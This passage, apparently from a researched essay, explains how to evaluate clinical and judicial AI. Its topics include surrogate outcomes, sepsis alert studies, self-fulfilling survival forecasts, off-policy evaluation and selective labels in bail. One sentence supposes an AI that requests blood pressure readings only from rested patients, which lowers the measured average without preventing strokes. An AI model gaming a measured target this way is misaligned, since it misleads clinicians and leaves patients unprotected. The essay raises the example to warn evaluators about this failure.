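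*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared care with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed notes from the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. At that rate, the tool would prevent one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. This difference could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

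A randomised trial followed, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported that officers with AI wrote better notes and that expert reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the group without it.

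These percentages probably understate the AI's performance slightly, because the two groups drew their patients from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

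The quality ratings may have been misleading, because physicians in both studies judged care largely from written notes, which AI Consult helps officers write. An officer who records the right diagnosis and a complete plan may still give the patient the same treatment as before. The trial provides some evidence for this. Officers with AI were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly for fever, and they started treatment for 17.4 percent of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, compared with 23.5 percent without AI. These subgroups were small, so the differences are unreliable, but neither suggests that the AI helped. Treatment failure is also hard to reduce because many patients with infections would have recovered whatever the officer wrote.

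Alternatively, the AI may have helped, but the trial was too small or too short to detect it. If treatment failures fell by 16 percent, the same proportion as diagnostic errors in the earlier study, the failure rate would drop from 2.0 to about 1.7 percent. By the sample-size formula above, detecting this drop would take about 28,000 patients in each group, and the trial analysed fewer than 4,700. It would need even more because patients who see the same officer tend to receive similar care. Finding and treating high blood pressure may also prevent a stroke ten years later, and fourteen days is far too short to observe that benefit.

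Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red warnings and judged 92 percent of the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of cases and partly in another 57.3 percent, so the trial measured the effect of offering advice rather than of following it. Ranji has cited the result to show that a better process need not produce better care, but the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from this process. It does make a large benefit within two weeks unlikely. The result gives no reason to let the system treat patients alone, since its advice, though rated highly, has not yet been shown to improve their health.

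### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which an early measure can replace a later outcome in a trial. Let T be the treatment, S the early measure and Y the later outcome. S must respond to the treatment and must predict Y. The most demanding condition is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

Once researchers know a patient's early measure, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the later outcome any better. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the early measure.

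A treatment can improve an early measure and still harm patients, as a trial of heart drugs showed. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular beats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The drugs killed some patients because they could also trigger a fatal rhythm.

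Blood pressure has been a much better proxy. In 2016, Dena Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials with about 614,000 participants. For every 10 millimetres of mercury reduction in systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading), strokes fell by 27 percent and deaths by 13 percent. Confidence in this proxy comes from many trials that measured both blood pressure and later outcomes, as well as from the observation that people with high blood pressure have more strokes.

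By Prentice's standard, the number of cancers found at screening is a poor proxy for deaths prevented. If AI finds more slow-growing tumours, the cancers found with it will be less dangerous on average than those found without it, so knowing whether radiologists used AI helps predict whether a woman will die of her cancer. Interval cancers are a better proxy because most have already caused symptoms. Neither measure can replace a count of deaths, but a hospital has more reason to trust an AI that reduces interval cancers than one that only increases detection.

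One early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. In 2019, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measures into a surrogate index. Researchers use old records that contain both the early measures and the later outcome to work out how the measures together predict the outcome. They then predict the outcome for everyone in a new trial, and the difference between the groups' average predictions estimates the treatment's long-term effect. In a test on a Californian job-training programme, employment over the first year and a half gave a good estimate of the effect over nine years.

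The index makes Prentice's condition easier to meet, because the early measures have to capture the treatment's effect only in combination. It also requires that the relationship in the old records still holds. An AI could break that relationship by improving the measures in ways that doctors did not. For example, if it learned to request blood pressure readings only when patients were well rested, it would lower the average reading without preventing any strokes.

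### Blood pressure and diabetes

A good proxy saves a great deal of time in evaluating an AI that adjusts blood pressure drugs. Suppose the AI lowers systolic pressure by 5 mmHg more than usual care does. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, a trial with about 141 patients in each group can detect the difference within a few months. By Ettehad and colleagues' estimate, the same reduction should prevent about 15 percent of strokes. If 4 percent of patients would otherwise have a stroke within five years, confirming the effect on strokes directly would take about 16,500 patients in each group and five years of follow-up.

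A health system could reasonably rely on the smaller trial and let the AI adjust doses within limits, with later review, but the pooled trials support this only for the kinds of drugs and patients they included. Two drugs can lower blood pressure by similar amounts but differ in how well they protect patients. In a large American trial reported in 2000, patients taking doxazosin developed heart failure about twice as often as those taking chlorthalidone, although their average systolic pressure was only 2 or 3 mmHg higher. If an AI were judged on blood pressure alone, choosing doxazosin would barely lower its score.

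The AI should choose among drugs that trials have linked to fewer strokes and deaths, and work towards a blood pressure target that a clinician has set with the patient. Its record should include harms that can appear early, such as fainting, falls and worsening kidney function, which could also go into a surrogate index. Very frail patients need closer review by a clinician, because trials have often excluded them and a fall may harm them more than slightly high blood pressure would.

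Diabetes needs more caution. The trial that ended in 1993 established that lowering average glucose, measured by HbA1c, protects the eyes in type 1 diabetes. But in 2008, the ACCORD trial reported on 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Intensive treatment lowered HbA1c to 6.4 percent, compared with 7.5 percent under standard treatment, but 257 people died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, after an average of three and a half years.

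HbA1c can therefore be a good proxy for eye damage but a misleading one for deaths. An AI might safely adjust a diabetes drug towards a target suited to the patient, but it should not lower the target just because doing so improves HbA1c. ACCORD's researchers discovered the harm because they counted deaths and had a randomly assigned comparison group, whereas a clinic that tracked only its own patients' HbA1c would have seen an improvement.

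## Decisions whose alternative is never seen: sepsis alerts, treatment choice and life support

Acting on a medical prediction can remove the evidence of whether it was right. When treatment prevents the harm that an alert predicted, the alert can look wrong even though it was useful. A mistaken forecast of death can also look right if doctors withdraw life support because of it and the patient dies. Comparing groups of patients can recover some of the missing evidence.

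### How treatment changes an alert's record

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high.

Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment saves 20 of the 30. The hospital then counts 10 flagged patients who deteriorated and 90 who did not, so the alert appears to be wrong for 90 percent of the patients it flags, when the true figure is 70 percent. Suppose also that another 20 patients deteriorate without triggering an alert. The alert then appears to have caught 10 of 30 cases, or 33 percent, when it actually flagged 30 of the 50 patients who were in danger, or 60 percent.

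A useless alert could produce the same count. If only 10 of the 100 flagged patients were ever in danger and treatment helped none of them, the hospital would again see 10 deteriorations and 90 apparent false alarms. A manager who switched off every alert with this record would remove some that were working well.

The figure of 20 patients saved from deterioration overstates the alert's contribution, because doctors recognise many cases of sepsis without it. If they would have saved 12 of the 20 anyway, the alert saved 8. A hospital deciding whether to keep the alert needs the smaller number, but cannot calculate it from the records of patients treated after an alert.

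### Alerts that follow the doctors

Treatment that begins before an alert, by contrast, makes the software look better than it is. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used. They analyzed scores from 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The model updated each patient's score every 20 minutes, and a score of 6 or more out of 100 could trigger an alert.

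Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They calculated it three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
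| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Before clinicians suspected sepsis, 5 percent of flagged patients had it, about the same as the 4.9 percent among all patients, so an alert at that stage gave doctors no useful information.

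Some of the drop occurred because hospitals have less data about a patient early in the stay. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also did worse on early data, but its AUROC fell only from 0.60 to 0.51.

Staff at Michigan received some of these alerts, so treatment after an alert could also have lowered the model's measured performance. Kamran and colleagues expected little distortion because an earlier study that excluded hospital stays eligible for alerts had found similar performance. This is plausible because the model mostly flagged patients whom doctors were already treating, so its alerts had little chance to change treatment.

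Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it on 198,494 visits at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUROC was 0.89 and did not fall when they used only scores from before the first order for cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 with only scores from before the first lactate test, but another measure of accuracy improved, so this result is hard to interpret. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged about a fifth of visits, and one in nine of those patients had sepsis. Because staff never saw the scores, the false alarms cannot be cases in which an alert led staff to prevent sepsis.

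The second version also did well with live alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 visits at four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The AUROCs were slightly lower, between 0.80 and 0.90, when they used only scores from before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis.

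Live alerts can distort such results in both directions. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis if they had organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, with suspicion inferred from a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that leads to early treatment may prevent the organ dysfunction, which removes a case from the count. But an alert may persuade a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause, which adds a case. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites, so either both effects were small or they roughly cancelled out.

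The timing of "onset" is also debatable. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis that Dutta and colleagues mainly used. The silent model's median warning came only 3.4 hours before that point. But clinicians are probably slower on a busy ward than when reading a vignette. In Wong and colleagues' study, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first relevant order, depending on the site.

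Averages across studies are a poor guide to how a model will perform at a particular hospital. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026), a systematic review, pooled 22 studies of predictions made more than four hours ahead. The average AUROC was 0.93, but the plausible range for a new study was 0.69 to 0.99. A high AUROC also would not show that the alerts help patients.

### Forecasts that cause what they predict

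A sepsis alert leads to more treatment for patients with bad forecasts. Elsewhere in medicine, a bad forecast leads to less treatment, and a harmful model can then appear to improve after doctors start using it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove this mathematically in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) and illustrate it with radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer.

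In one example, a hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it and they would benefit most.

To see what happens to the model's score, suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Suppose also that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but raises survival from 30 to 50 percent for fast-growing ones.

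| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.55 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.65 |

After the change there are 90 survivors and 110 deaths, which make 9,900 possible pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. In 4,200 pairs, the survivor had the slow-growing tumour and the other patient the fast-growing one, as the model predicted. In another 4,500, both had the same kind of tumour, and each such tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore

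(4,200 + 2,250) / 9,900 ≈ 0.65.

Twenty more people have died, and the model is better at predicting who will die.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their general result for a model that estimates a patient's chance of survival from a feature with two values, such as slow or fast growth. Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one. With it, they treat only patients whose estimated chance of survival is above a threshold. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if survival falls in either of the two groups defined by the feature. They prove that if the treatment never reduces survival in either group, a model used in this way is always self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if everyone used to receive the treatment and the group that loses it would have benefited.

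The AUROC rises because the patients who lose the treatment already had the worse forecast, so their survival falls further below that of the others. If nobody had received the treatment before, the same rule would add it for patients with good forecasts. The gap between the groups would again widen and the AUROC would rise, but because those patients were doing better. A rising AUROC can therefore accompany harm or benefit, depending on what doctors did before. The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy on old records, so even an excellent validation study cannot rule out the harmful case.

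Conversely, the AUROC falls when doctors start giving an effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously went without it, as happens with a useful sepsis alert.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, is more informative. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes, because doctors either made the same treatment decisions as before or changed a treatment that had no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 50 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 30 percent do. If nothing else had changed at the hospital, that gap would show that using the model had harmed patients. For the sepsis alert, a predicted rate of 30 percent and an observed rate of 10 percent would likewise show a benefit.

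In practice, something else has usually changed, such as the mix of patients or another treatment. Hospitals may also respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. The new version would be well calibrated, predicting 30 percent survival for fast-growing tumours, and the 20 avoidable deaths would look like the normal course of the disease.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring AI focused mostly on predictive performance. They want hospitals to monitor treatments and patients' outcomes instead. Their theorem applies to a model with one binary feature, used in a hospital that previously treated all patients alike, whereas in practice treatment varies between doctors. It proves that predictive accuracy cannot guarantee safety, but it doesn't show how often accurate models do harm.

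### Life support

A prediction can most directly cause its own outcome when it forecasts death and the response is to stop treatment. Many people whose hearts restart after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. Doctors estimate the chance of recovery, and if it seems very poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. If they do, the patient dies and the forecast counts as correct.

Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, built a model that predicts which intensive care patients with brain injuries and other serious neurological illness will die in hospital. When they tested it on 5,236 patients from other hospitals, about 70 percent of those it classed as high-risk survived. If doctors had withdrawn life support from everyone in the high-risk group, most of those survivors would have died, and the model's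 predictions of death would have been right nearly every time instead of 30 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues rule out using the model as the sole basis for withdrawing life support. Their data also did not separate deaths after withdrawal from other deaths, so the model may partly predict doctors' decisions to withdraw life support.

An AI that learns from new cases could make this worse. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, think AI could ethically help to settle disputes about whether treatment is futile, but they warn that it may learn from deaths that its own forecasts brought about. They suggest giving such outcomes less weight in training. That would slow the feedback but could not supply the missing outcomes. If a hospital always withdraws treatment from patients with a certain brain scan result, it has no data on how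 such patients fare when treatment continues.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many comatose patients who died might have recovered. Of the 2,391 patients they studied at one American centre, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological forecast, and 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, often after decisions that may have limited their care. Three or four experts reviewed each of these 1,431 deaths and separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if full treatment had continued.

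In 64 percent of cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1 percent or more, but all the experts agreed on this in only 16 percent. In 14 percent of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 10 percent or more. Most of these patients would probably have died anyway, but some might have lived, and nobody can say which. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Their experience also comes from hospitals where doctors withdraw life support from patients like these.

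This weakens the case for relying on a doctor's approval as a safeguard. A doctor who reviews an AI's forecast has learned from the same kind of distorted record as the AI. In 48 percent of Elmer and colleagues' cases, some experts' estimates were above the 1 percent line and others' were below it, so a single reviewer's verdict could depend on who was on duty. A doctor can still check other relevant things, such as whether sedatives are still affecting the patient and what the patient would have wanted.

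Better evidence comes from patients whose treatment continued. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Some of those 33 had shown signs in the first week that doctors usually consider ominous. Of the 29 whose reflexes were tested, 5 lacked pupil and corneal reflexes, and of the 19 who had an electrical recording of the brain, 2 had a highly abnormal one.

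Combining tests and repeating them made the forecasts much more reliable. Of the 16 patients who had at least two unfavourable results in the tests from the first two weeks, none had a good outcome. By the method used earlier for Utah's audits, the true recovery rate for such patients could still be as high as 17 percent, which is far too high to justify withdrawing life support on this evidence alone. But Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely or never withdrew life support, that also found no good recoveries among patients with two unfavourable results. An AI's forecasts could be tested against the outcomes of patients like those in South Korea and Italy before any hospital used them.

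The rule could not identify most of the German patients who had poor outcomes, because only about a quarter of them had two unfavourable results. Guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before making a forecast, but in Elmer and colleagues' study, a quarter of the withdrawals of life support for poor neurological prognosis happened within about 37 hours. An AI that gave a confident forecast on the first day could encourage more of these early withdrawals, and nobody could then learn whether the forecast was wrong.

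### Choosing treatments from old records

An AI that recommends treatments faces the same problem at every step. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned from intensive care patients' records how to treat sepsis. Every four hours, it recommended one of 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers estimated that its choices would lead to better survival than the doctors' choices, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended. Both findings came from old records, because the researchers had not tested it on patients.

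The method for estimating how an untested policy would perform is off-policy evaluation. In its commonest form, researchers give more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the AI would have chosen. For a patient with k treatment decisions, the weight is

w = [p_AI(a₁) / p_doc(a₁)] × [p_AI(a₂) / p_doc(a₂)] × … × [p_AI(a_k) / p_doc(a_k)],

where a₁ is the first treatment the patient received, p_AI(a₁) is the probability that the AI would have chosen it in that situation, and p_doc(a₁) is the probability that doctors would have. The weighted average of the patients' outcomes estimates how patients would fare under the AI. With only one decision, this works well if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) compares the method to picking out the past patients whose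 treatment matched the AI's.

With many decisions, hardly any patients match. Suppose the AI always makes one definite choice, and doctors make the same choice half the time. After one step, 5,000 of 10,000 records still match. After ten steps, the number is

10,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 10.

If 3 of those 10 patients died, the estimated death rate under the AI would be 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. A hospital would need about a million records to expect one match after 20 steps, which a patient reaches in just over three days at one decision every four hours.

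Researchers measure this loss with the effective sample size,

(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_n²).

If all n patients have equal weight, the formula gives n. If one patient has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, it gives about 4, because that one patient's outcome largely determines the result.

Recent studies report very small effective samples. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated an AI that chose drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke. The evaluation set had 44,894 patients, but its effective size was about 94, or 0.2 percent, compared with the 10 percent minimum in a common rule of thumb. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample of 2.46 out of 500 for a policy fitted to imitate the doctors' own decisions. If the effective sample is this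 small for an imitation of ordinary care, the method can hardly establish that a very different policy is better. The same paper cites an earlier sepsis study with an effective sample of 3.33 out of 2,531.

Several methods use more of the records, but each has a drawback. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes treating the AI as if it occasionally chose at random, so that a patient whose care differed from the AI's choice at one step still counts slightly toward the estimate. The estimate then applies to a slightly different policy from the one a hospital would use. Other researchers weight each decision separately, or add a second model that predicts what would have happened under treatments the patient did not receive. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) does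 both. Such estimates are steadier, but where few patients received the treatment the AI recommended, they depend on the second model's predictions.

Sparse data can also make dangerous treatments look good. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a 2019 critique of this kind. Among the sickest patients, the usual treatments have consistently poor results because so many die, while a rare treatment may have a high estimated value by luck. Suppose half of very sick patients die whatever doctors do, and only ten of them went without vasopressors. The chance that three or fewer of those ten died is about 17 percent, and that result would make withholding the drugs look much better than giving them. An algorithm that searches 25 options for thousands of situations will find many such accidents. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) mentions a policy that recommended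 less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis.

Larger databases would reduce the role of luck but would not remove confounding, because the weights can correct only for differences that someone recorded. A doctor may give more vasopressors to a patient who looks grey and confused, without recording either observation. If such patients die more often, high doses look harmful in the records, and an AI that recommends lower doses appears to save lives.

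Russell Jeter and colleagues were among the critics of the AI Clinician. Its developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They denied that their evaluation favoured the AI by selecting the least sick patients, but accepted that "little inference can be drawn" where the AI and the doctors differ. This is a serious limitation, because those are the cases for which a hospital would adopt the AI. Off-policy evaluation may help researchers decide which policies are worth testing, but it is not good enough evidence for letting an AI choose treatments alone or for telling doctors to defer to it.

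### What experiments can recover

To test an alert in a randomised trial, a hospital can run the software for every patient and randomly choose whether staff see each alert. The patients whose alerts stay hidden show what happens under usual care. In the earlier example, 18 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without the alert and 10 with it. By the usual sample-size formula, about 290 flagged patients in each group would be enough to detect that difference, and a large hospital could recruit them within weeks. A trial to detect a difference in deaths would need many more patients.

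Hospitals have run randomized trials of sepsis alerts, with mixed results. In 2019, Lance Downing and colleagues reported a trial at Stanford that randomly showed or hid the alerts for about 1,100 ward patients. The alerts made no detectable difference to how soon doctors ordered new antibiotics. In 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues reported on 598 emergency patients in Cleveland. When doctors saw a warning and a pharmacist was notified, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial could not separate the warning's effect from the pharmacist's, but the hospital only needed to know whether the combination worked.

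Hiding alerts at random can understate their effect when the same staff treat both groups. A doctor who learns from the alerts may become quicker to recognise sepsis in patients whose alerts are hidden, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend randomly choosing which caregivers, rather than which patients, have access to a model. This usually requires more patients.

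A hospital that plans to give every ward the software can randomise the order in which they get it. In the SCREEN trial, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues reported in 2024, 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals switched from silent to live sepsis alerts in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with live alerts than with silent ones, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The alerts used a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, so the result supports screening for sepsis but not any particular AI.

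Without randomisation, before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Dutta and colleagues describe a study in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44 percent after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model. But the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and the alerts may have led staff to diagnose a larger number of mild cases. If 20 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die, and the hospital then also diagnoses 50 milder cases who all survive, the death rate falls from 20 to 13 percent even though the number of deaths is the same.

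Poursoltan and colleagues suggest using the alert threshold as a natural experiment, a method called regression discontinuity. If the threshold is 30, for example, staff receive an alert for patients who score 31 but not for those who score 29, though the two groups are almost equally ill. A sudden drop in deaths just above the threshold would suggest that the alerts save lives. The comparison applies only to patients near the threshold, and it fails if staff can see the scores and also respond to a 29.

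Silent deployment cannot replace these designs, but it is a sensible first step because it can reveal, before anyone has to respond to alerts, whether a model merely follows what doctors are already doing.

Treatment recommendations can be tested in similar trials. A hospital could randomly choose which doctors see the AI's advice and let them reject it. Off-policy researchers often say that they cannot test their policies directly on intensive care patients. This is true of an AI that acts alone without earlier evidence, but doctors in this trial would still make the decisions. The measured effect may be small if they seldom follow the advice.

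A hospital could randomise whether doctors see an AI's forecast in addition to the usual tests, then count how many patients in each group wake up. Randomising the withdrawal of life support itself would be unethical. If fewer patients woke when doctors saw the forecast, the hospital would know that showing it was harmful, but not which patients would otherwise have woken. Few of these patients recover, so several hospitals would probably have to take part.

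### What a reviewer can learn from an override

All these designs estimate averages, so even a perfect trial cannot tell a doctor whether overruling the AI helped a particular patient.

Suppose that when a doctor and the AI recommend different treatments and both are reasonable, a hospital randomly decides whose choice to follow. With the doctor's choice, 85 percent of patients survive, compared with 80 percent with the AI's. About 900 patients in each group would be enough to detect this difference. The hospital would then have good reason to let doctors override the AI in such cases.

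Now take one patient who survived after an override. At least 5 in every 100 patients must live only with the doctor's choice, since otherwise the two survival rates could not differ by 5 points. At most 20 in 100 can, because only 20 die with the AI's choice. Of the 85 who survive with the doctor's choice, the override therefore saved between 5 and 20. The chance that it saved this patient is between

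5/85 ≈ 6 percent and 20/85 ≈ 24 percent.

A larger trial would give more precise estimates of the two survival rates, but it would not narrow this range. The patient would most likely have lived either way, and if so, the doctor is wrong to remember the case as a successful override.

Doctors who judge overrides by what happened next will therefore often draw the wrong conclusion. Most patients in this example survive, so most decisions will seem justified, whether the doctor overrode the AI or accepted its advice. Hospitals can give reviewers better feedback by telling them how groups of similar overrides turned out in a trial. A trial might show, for instance, that doctors do better than the AI when they reduce fluids for patients with heart failure but worse when they delay vasopressors. A reviewer could use that information in the next case without knowing whether the last override was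 right.

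## Bail, child protection and lending: when the decision hides the outcome

Hospital staff can see what happens to a patient after a decision, but in bail, lending and child protection, one of the possible decisions prevents the event being predicted. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, and an applicant who is refused a loan cannot default. If a court removes a child from home, nobody learns whether the child would have been safe there.

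Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Records of released defendants cover only the people judges considered safe enough to release, so they provide little evidence of how well an AI would assess everyone else.

### What the missing outcomes could be

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of the 700 fail, meaning that they miss a court date or commit another crime. If the judges had released everyone, the failure rate would depend on the 300 they detained. If none of the 300 would have failed, the rate is 140/1,000, or 14 percent. If all of them would have, it is 440/1,000, or 44 percent. In general, if judges release a share r of defendants and a share f of those fail, the rate under full release lies between

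r × f and r × f + (1 − r).

The width of this range is 1 − r, the share of defendants detained. Even records of a million defendants would not narrow it if judges still detained 30 percent of them.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If the detained defendants are at least as risky on average as the released ones, the lower limit rises to 20 percent. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that bail is more complicated than a choice between release and jail. A judge may set an amount of money that the defendant may or may not pay. Some of the 300 may therefore be in jail because they are poor, so the assumption may not hold.

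The same uncertainty affects any AI that disagrees with the judges. Suppose it would release 100 of the defendants the judges detained and detain 100 of those they released, 50 of whom failed. The swap would prevent those 50 failures and add between 0 and 100 new ones, so the net result could be anywhere from 50 fewer failures to 50 more.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this variation in a method called contraction. It starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. The AI ranks them by risk, and the researchers count the riskiest as detained until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They then compare the failure rate among the remaining defendants with the rate among those the stricter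 judge released.

In this invented example, each judge sees 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Released | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 700 | 140 |
| Lenient judge | 850 | 185 |
| Lenient judge, with the AI detaining 150 more | 700 | 105 |
| Lenient judge, with the AI detaining 70 more | 780 | 140 |

With the AI's help, the lenient judge would match the strict judge's release rate with 35 fewer failures, or match the strict judge's number of failures while jailing 80 fewer people. This comparison doesn't require guessing what detained defendants would have done. Because the two judges' defendants are alike, the lenient judge's record also narrows the earlier range for the failure rate if everyone were released, from 14–44 percent to 18.5–33.5 percent.

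But the 150 people whom the lenient judge detained stay in jail throughout the test. The judge may have detained them because of something that isn't in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Contraction therefore tests an AI added to a lenient judge, not an AI alone, and it cannot show whether the AI could safely have released some of the 150.

Some defendants would also be detained by nearly every judge, or are ineligible for bail by law. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that standard corrections fail for these defendants, because those methods need everyone to have some chance of release, and proposes using the experts' knowledge instead. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the approach, if decision-makers consistently reject a kind of case, researchers assume that it would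 have turned out badly. Under this assumption, researchers cannot discover that all the judges are wrong about the same people.

In the best-known application, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm mainly to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Judges released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

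In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, following the algorithm's ranking cut crime (here mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. These gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

The simulation releases some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved from released defendants with similar records. If the judges had good reasons for detention that the records don't show, the true gains are smaller. The comparison of strict and lenient judges doesn't depend on such an estimate, and it also favoured the algorithm over some judges. The evidence that judges rank risk poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the gains.

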